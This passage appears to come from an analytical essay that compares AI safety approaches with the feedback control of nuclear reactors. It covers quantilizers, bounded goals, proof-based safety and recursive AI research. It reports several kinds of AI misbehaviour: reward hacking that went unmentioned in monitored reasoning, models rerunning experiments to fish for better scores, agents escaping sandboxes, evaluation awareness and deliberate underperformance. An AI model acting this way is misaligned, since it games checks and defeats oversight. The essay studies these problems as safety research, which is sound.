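The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference source. If one human trade in a thousand causes a crash, and each crash counts as 1 unit of harm, the reference source's expected harm is 0.001 per trade. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1 per trade, or one crash in ten trades. It reaches that limit only if all the trades that cause crashes are among the top-scoring 1 percent.

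This is a much stricter limit than a small KL. In the heavy-tailed example, a model with a KL of 0.0003 made faulty answers ten trillion times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely.

The bound also resembles the earlier limits on arbitrary controllers, because it holds however the actions are ranked, even if a hostile network scores them. The factor 1/q corresponds to the network's authority, and the reference source's harm corresponds to the plant. The bound holds whether or not anyone measures that harm.

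According to *Explained simply quantilizers*, Taylor's most important result was that no other method gives a better guarantee if all you know about the harm is that the reference source causes a limited amount on average. The post also describes a simpler version that is almost as good, in which the system samples N actions and takes the best. Its expected harm is at most N times that of the reference source, so with N = 100 the bound in the trading example is again 0.1.

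However, one chance in ten is far too high for a serious disaster, especially if the system acts repeatedly. Ten independent trades at that risk would have about a 65 percent chance of causing at least one crash, compared with about 1 percent for the human traders. If a harmful plan needs two unlikely steps and the system quantilizes each step separately, the factors can multiply, making the plan 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as likely. A quantilizer needs to choose between whole plans for the bound to cover the combined effect of their steps.

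The bound is only as reliable as the reference source. A model trained to imitate careful traders may imitate them badly in a market it has never seen, and nobody would know whether its expected harm is still 0.001. Engineers build the random choice outside the model that ranks the actions, but the reference source is usually a trained model itself. Building the selection into a model's own weights would be harder still. In Forethought's newsletter, a researcher behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

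A smaller q also doesn't guarantee better results. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scoring errors are independent of the true values and have much heavier tails, then as the minimum score for choosing an action rises, the chosen actions eventually become no better on average than the reference source's. A very small q could therefore loosen the limit on harm with almost no improvement in the actions.

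Newer methods also start from a trusted policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lets a system improve on a safe policy while keeping its expected loss below a level the user chooses. It estimates the new policy's loss from records of the safe one, giving more weight to actions the new policy would take more often. Such records may contain few examples of rare disasters. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead hands control to a cautious policy for the rest of the run before the expected total harm can pass a limit. This resembles the Simplex architecture and depends on a sound estimate of how much harm could follow.

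### Goals that include "enough"

With most rewards, more is better, so a system always has a reason to go further. A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a set level. It doesn't need to find the most extreme option, but it might still choose an extreme one, since that also scores above the level. Kwa and colleagues note that their result on choosing from high scores could also describe a satisficer.

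Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues that goals should penalise too much as well as too little. His model is homeostasis, the way the body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he suggests a score of the form

−Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

where xᵢ is the present level of one quantity, xᵢ* its target and wᵢ its importance. An agent that has to make 100 paperclips would then lose as much by making 110 as by making 90. Once it had 100, it could stop. Pihlakas expects such an agent to have less reason to go to extremes or resist being switched off.

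In theory, this closely resembles the temperature coefficient, because the incentive to return to the target grows in proportion to the distance from it, just as the ARE lost reactivity in proportion to its warming. But the incentive works only through the agent's choices, so an agent with too many paperclips stops only if it has learned the goal and counts the paperclips correctly.

Pihlakas points out that squaring the deviation can also cause trouble, because a target the agent can never reach would stay the furthest from being satisfied and might take up all of the agent's attention. He suggests that agents would sometimes have to give up such goals.

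Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could follow goals like these when a prompt explained them. In one task, a model had to keep a number near a target for 100 steps by choosing how much to add at each step. The number also changed at each step by a random amount between −5 and +3, which averaged −1, so adding about 1 per step was enough.

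The model earned one point for each unit it added to a number. It also lost ten points for every unit of difference between the number and its target whenever they were more than ten apart, so at 20 above the target it lost 200 points a step. A harder version had two such numbers, each with its own target. After every step, the model received its scores for each number separately.

The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into one of several patterns, such as pushing a quantity far past its target or pursuing one goal and neglecting the other, even though this lost them points. They had learned to wait for an excess to fall when there was one quantity to manage, but had trouble doing so with two. The drift began long before the record of earlier steps filled the models' available memory. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that the models started to copy their own past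 actions instead of responding to the results.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Nobody had trained them on homeostatic rewards, so the experiment doesn't fully test Pihlakas's proposal. It does show that a model can understand a bounded goal and start well without staying within the bounds.

In another task in the same experiment, the program enforced a different kind of limit. The models had to divide their effort between two goals, using at most ten units in total per step. If an answer exceeded that limit, the program discarded it and prompted the model again. This capped the total effort but didn't prevent a model from neglecting one of the goals.

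### Proofs about what a system will do

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a mathematical guarantee of safety. In their design, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The verifier can also check individual outputs and let through only those that pass, much like a shield but with a far larger model of the world.

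Their main argument is that tests can't cover everything a system may encounter. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. Self-driving cars might complete a million test miles safely, but other drivers may behave differently once they are used to such cars. A system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof could cover all these cases if the world model included them.

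Tegmark describes a more direct approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A neural network had learned to add numbers, and an automated method converted its learned algorithm into ordinary code. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The proven program could replace the network, so the guarantee would no longer depend on training. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition has a specification that everyone accepts.

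Dickson accepts that proofs work well for software but doubts that they can guarantee what happens in the physical world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which showed that the program would run as designed but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

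The world model would also need far more detail than scientists can supply. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain dangerous organisms. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. He adds that even a sound proof wouldn't show that a particular machine was built as the proof assumes.

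A commenter on Dickson's post replies that Dickson's argument addresses a harder problem than the one Tegmark and Omohundro pose. A synthesiser could check for certain known pathogens without predicting the effects of every possible sequence. That seems right, but the narrower guarantee wouldn't cover a new pathogen.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues more broadly that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it never leaves out something that could happen. For instance, to prove that a machine stays below 50 degrees, engineers need an upper limit on its temperature, not the temperature at every moment. A monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they differ. Operators could also verify a system for a short period at a time and shut it down when that period ends unless it passes again.

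A critic of Ammann's post dismisses the idea that such models could be both safe and useful, and argues that anyone with a real guarantee wouldn't need a monitor. The second point is weak, because every guarantee about a plant rests on assumptions, and a monitor can check whether they still hold. The ARE's crew, for example, kept their scram circuits even though the reactor regulated itself.

The doubt about useful models is harder to answer, especially when people are part of the plant. Another comment on the post asks how anyone would bound the ways people might react psychologically, or specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. If the model allowed for every possible human reaction, the verifier would have to reject almost every message.

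Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, instead of having to verify existing ones. He also expected AI to prove theorems as well as a PhD mathematician by 2026. AI has since passed that level, which makes proofs much easier to find. But Dickson's objections are mostly about the earlier steps of describing the world and defining what counts as harm.

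Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of these obstacles are fundamental. He shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This fits Omohundro's advice to choose designs that are easy to check, since a problem that is hard in general can be easy for systems designed to be checked.

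The main programme that funded this work has changed its plans. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for requiring gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have the necessary skills without a specialised team. ARIA moved £18 million from training such models to building verification tools. By May 2026, Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

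The programme now focuses first on computer security. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the connections that control power grids and water systems. The proof has to show only that the firewall blocks everything outside its rules, whoever sends it, so it doesn't need a model of human psychology or of the AI system that might attack. The firewall would therefore be a more dependable limit on authority, and would work even against an AI system that nobody had managed to make safe.

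## Where does the comparison with learned AI systems break down?

The comparison breaks down because harm from an AI system is not one physical quantity that feedback can act on, as the fuel's temperature was, and because a capable system may change the conditions that a guarantee depends on. It holds up much better for a learned controller that only runs one machine. To argue that an AI system could be safe in the way the reactor was, someone would have to defend six premises:

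1. Harm is a single quantity, as temperature is.
2. The feedback acts on that quantity, not on a signal that stands for it.
3. The feedback is negative, so a rise leads to a fall.
4. The controller does not search for gaps in its limits or alter the plant.
5. The feedback that engineers measure in tests stays the same in use.
6. A system that follows demand is safe.

At high power the ARE came close to meeting the first five. It met the last only with the help of interlocks.

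### Harm is not one number

A runaway chain reaction does its damage through heat, which adds up in the same units across the core and makes the fuel expand. The harms from an AI system have no common unit. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of the company's most capable models, has separate threat models for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A developer could combine scores for these harms into one total, but the total could fall while one of the harms grew. If a training run changed a model's scores from 5 for cyberattacks and 5 for manipulation to 9 and 0, the total would fall from 10 to 9 and the change would count as an improvement.

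Better measurement alone would not fix this. The ARE was protected because the damage could happen only through a change in a physical quantity, and nobody has found a similar quantity for AI. Writing a program with a hidden security flaw takes about as much electricity as writing one without it, and the flaw may do no damage for years.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Capability ought to be easier to measure than harm, since an evaluator can set a task and see whether the model completes it.

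This objection is weak for a controller that runs a single machine. Engineers can list the ways a reactor or a power grid fails and match each to a measurable quantity, such as fuel temperature or grid frequency. There are usually several such quantities, and keeping one within its limit does not keep the others within theirs, but the list is short enough to check.

### Training acts on a signal

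The ARE's fuel expanded as it heated up, whereas training changes a model in response to a score that covers only part of what the model did.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what this led to in one training run at Google. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In this run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

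The shortcuts themselves seem to have become more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's full report in which the 61 percent refers to hacking-related terms in the reasoning. Over the same run, features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking rose by 26 percent.

Suppose the number of shortcuts rose by that much too. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end there would be 126, of which it mentioned 80 and left out 46. A developer would have recorded a fall of about 10 percent by counting only mentioned shortcuts, or 61 percent by counting suspicious words. The real number would have risen by a quarter, as if a reactor's feedback had lowered its thermometer readings but left the fuel hot.

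Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty did not cover the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The run that penalised the reasoning was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

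How much this matters depends on the task. When a program checks a mathematical proof line by line, the score is almost identical to what people care about, so training can act on that nearly directly. Engineers who train a controller in a simulator can similarly base the reward on the simulated fuel temperature instead of a sensor reading. The simulator may not match the real plant, but the plant's own feedback, if it has any, will still respond to the real temperature.

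### Does AI research feed on itself?

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones. As the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Technical primer* (2026), more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. That feedback would be positive, like the effect of steam at Chernobyl.

The strongest evidence that the loop already works comes from the AI company Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes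 other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of capability growth. Capability grows through both better software and more computing power. If each normally supplied half of the growth and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

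Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to allow for the easiest discoveries running out sooner, but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

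On these figures, a tenfold increase in work only doubles progress, so the loop has heavy losses. Cotra is alarmed because each improvement in AI could speed up work on the next, making the gains compound.

Other tests suggest that AI cannot yet do the whole job of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but only 15 percent after accounting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research in October 2026, although AI had automated some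 parts.

These findings are compatible. AI can save researchers most of the time they spend writing and fixing code and still be unable to come up with the next good idea. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI does best.

### Slowing down is not the same as turning back

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Call the returns r, and suppose that doubling the total research done so far doubles the quality of AI software r times. Suppose too that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to that quality. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next ones go as follows:

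| Returns, r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

With r = 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings in under three and a half years. That is impossible, so something the model leaves out would have to prevent it, such as a shortage of computing power or the time it takes to train a new system.

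This threshold resembles the one at k = 1, where k is the reactor's multiplication factor. But the reactor's power falls when k is below one, whereas AI keeps improving when r is below one, only more and more slowly. Diminishing returns therefore differ from a negative temperature coefficient, because they slow the growth of capability but never reverse it.

Nobody knows r well enough to settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate relies on less reliable data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

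Human work sets the pace of AI-assisted research much as delayed neutrons, though few, set the pace of a chain reaction. Suppose one round of research takes ten days, of which AI works for one and people spend nine choosing what to try and judging the results. Making the AI ten times faster shortens the round only to 9.1 days. Removing the human steps as well shortens it to a tenth of a day. According to AISI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. A company that automated those decisions could therefore speed up its research suddenly, even if its AI had improved only a little.

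### Can society act as the load?

The main opposing view is that the speed of human and organisational change will do more than AI progress to determine how fast society changes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

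On this view, hospitals, courts and companies limit AI's effects much as the ARE's blower limited its power. The likeness is only partial, because surplus heat in the ARE slowed the chain reaction, while AI models don't become less capable when companies produce more capability than hospitals can absorb. Weak sales could eventually cut research funding, but that would take months or years and depend on investors' patience.

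An AI company can use its own new model for research as soon as training ends, without waiting for a regulator or a hospital to change. Some harmful uses, such as breaking into computer networks, also need little organisational change and no formal trials. Slow institutions therefore restrain AI's effects on society more than they restrain the research loop, and they probably restrain the beneficial effects most. Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences, with more effort going into society's ability to withstand harm, rather than relying on slowness for safety.

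None of this applies to a neural network that turns a microreactor's control drums, because the network does not design its successor. The relevant sign is that of the reactor's own feedback, which engineers can measure.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's narrow margin

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI see reactors as a warning about AI rather than a reassurance. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One of their comparisons concerns the narrow margin between a working reactor and a disaster. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, the book's online supplement on the first reactor (1942), puts that margin at 0.65 percent, or one dollar of reactivity. A chain reaction has to get close to that edge to be useful, and "if you go 0.65 percent further, it explodes".

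The margin is real, but what happens beyond it depends on the reactor. TRIGA reactors routinely survive exceeding a dollar of reactivity, but SL-1 did not. A warning based only on the width of the margin leaves out how the reactor responds beyond it, which the designers could choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is stronger when it concerns what the builders knew. The Chicago reactor's builders predicted the 16,000-fold rise in its radioactivity in detail. TRIGA's designers could likewise choose a fuel that would end a burst, because they understood what made its reactivity fall. AI developers have no such theory, and they cannot yet say whether r is above or below one, let alone choose its value. The history of reactors therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's demand for understanding more than their picture of an explosion just past a threshold.

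Published replies mostly dispute how fast AI could improve itself. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traces the idea of a self-improvement loop to Yudkowsky's writing of 2007 and 2008. He accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff, a sudden leap to far greater capability. Lambert wrote before METR's findings at Anthropic, though he already expected a year or more of rapid progress. Kapoor and colleagues object that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. Neither reply would help if the loop ran quickly inside a single company, where those obstacles are fewest.

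### A controller that can change the plant

A learned system can search for gaps in its constraints, and training can reinforce the use of any it finds. Neither is true of neutrons, which escape through gaps in the shielding by chance, without making the next escape more likely.

A controller that could only move the rods could not exceed the ARE's temperature limit, u/|α|, however intelligent it was. But it could exceed that limit if it could persuade a technician to load more uranium, which raises u, or to replace the salt with one that expands less, which lowers |α|. In the simple plant x′ = 0.8x + u, giving the controller a second actuator of the same strength would double the limit on x, and letting it change the 0.8 to 1 would remove the limit.

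An AI agent that writes code and sends messages may have options like these. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them and took unauthorised actions. He objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software. He may be right, but a limit has still failed if an agent finds a gap in it by chance while pursuing an ordinary task.

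In a milder example from Epoch AI's experiment, the gap was in the scoring. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. With enough repeats, chance alone makes a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 points above the true value. The transcripts show that the models had identified this problem before going ahead, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

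A small network that reads six sensors and commands one motor cannot write to a technician. Its training is still a kind of search, so it may come to depend on an error in the simulator, but after training it can only send commands to the motor.

General models have started to blur this distinction. Rao's *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (2026) describes how Google's model controlled Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. To learn to open a pedal bin and throw away drink cans, the model first built a simulated copy of the bin. Spot's motors are no stronger under this model than under a simple program, so the physical limit on the robot's force remains. But that limit no longer covers everything the controller can do, because the model can also write software. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind combines physical safeguards with safeguards on the meaning of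 instructions and on how people operate the robot. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

### Tests that stop being true

For a given rise in temperature, the ARE's salt would have expanded by the same proportion in a laboratory, in the core or on board an aircraft, so the crew could measure the temperature coefficient one night and rely on it the next day. Coefficients do change, sometimes dangerously, but they change with factors engineers can list, such as temperature, power and rod position.

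A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than a reactor's measured temperature coefficient. Suppose testers give a model 3,000 tasks and it does nothing harmful. By the statistical rule of three, they can be 95 percent confident that it causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. If people then give it a million tasks a day, that rate still allows up to a thousand harmful results daily. The estimate also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the tasks the model will later face. Engineers can measure a coefficient at a few temperatures and estimate the values between them, but requests in ordinary language don't lie along a scale, so testers can't fill in the gaps the same way.

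Unlike the reactor's salt, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Google's report covers both evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is under test, and deliberate underperformance. A model that did badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills would seem safer than it was.

Memorisation can also change what a test measures. Epoch AI meant its task to test invention, but by the time the researchers finished writing up their results, the published method was probably in newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. Its write-up never named the method, although the model had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation. Owen and Bye concluded that the score came mostly from memorisation, so the task no longer measured the ability it had measured in older models.

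Developers can also miss a property because nobody has thought of a test for it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better able to control what appears in its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not exist yet. Anyone who relied on reading the model's reasoning would have trusted it more than they should have.

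Engineers can test narrow controllers much better. A network with a few sensor inputs has a limited range of situations to test, and it cannot distinguish a test from normal use unless the readings differ. The tests still have to cover how long the controller runs as well as its sensor values, as the long runs of Tunkle and colleagues' microreactor network showed.

### Who sets the demand?

If someone solved all these problems and built an AI system that did exactly what people asked, it would resemble the ARE at its best, and it would be only as safe as the people giving it instructions.

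Drawing a megawatt from the ARE had the same effect on the core no matter who was running the blower or why, so the designers could protect the reactor by limiting how much heat anyone drew. With AI, the danger often depends on what the user asks for. Answering one short question about a flaw in a hospital's software can do more harm than a month of heavy use by an accountant, so limiting the amount of use helps little, and making the system more obedient makes it more useful to an attacker.

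Google therefore assesses misuse separately from loss of control. Its safeguards include monitoring after release, action against users' accounts and a trusted access programme. These serve the same purpose as the interlocks on the ARE's blower, but they require judging what a request is for, since a security engineer and a thief may ask the same question about the same flaw.

Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones when malicious requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 99 percent of malicious requests and 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless.

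A developer can instead train the model to refuse harmful requests, but the model then no longer simply follows demand. Its safety depends on its own judgement, which can fail in all the ways that other trained dispositions can.

The demand on a machine is usually a number that engineers can cap physically. In the ARE, the cooling system's capacity set that cap. A hostile operator could still have done damage below it, but the designers could identify those dangers in advance and build an interlock for each.

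Automated AI research would raise the problem in another form, because the system could end up setting its own demand. If AI chose the research goals as well as doing the research, it would be like an ARE whose blower sped up whenever the reactor's power rose. The extra cooling would raise the power further, until the blower reached its top speed. The fuel's negative temperature coefficient wouldn't stop this rise, because it makes the reactor's power follow the cooling.
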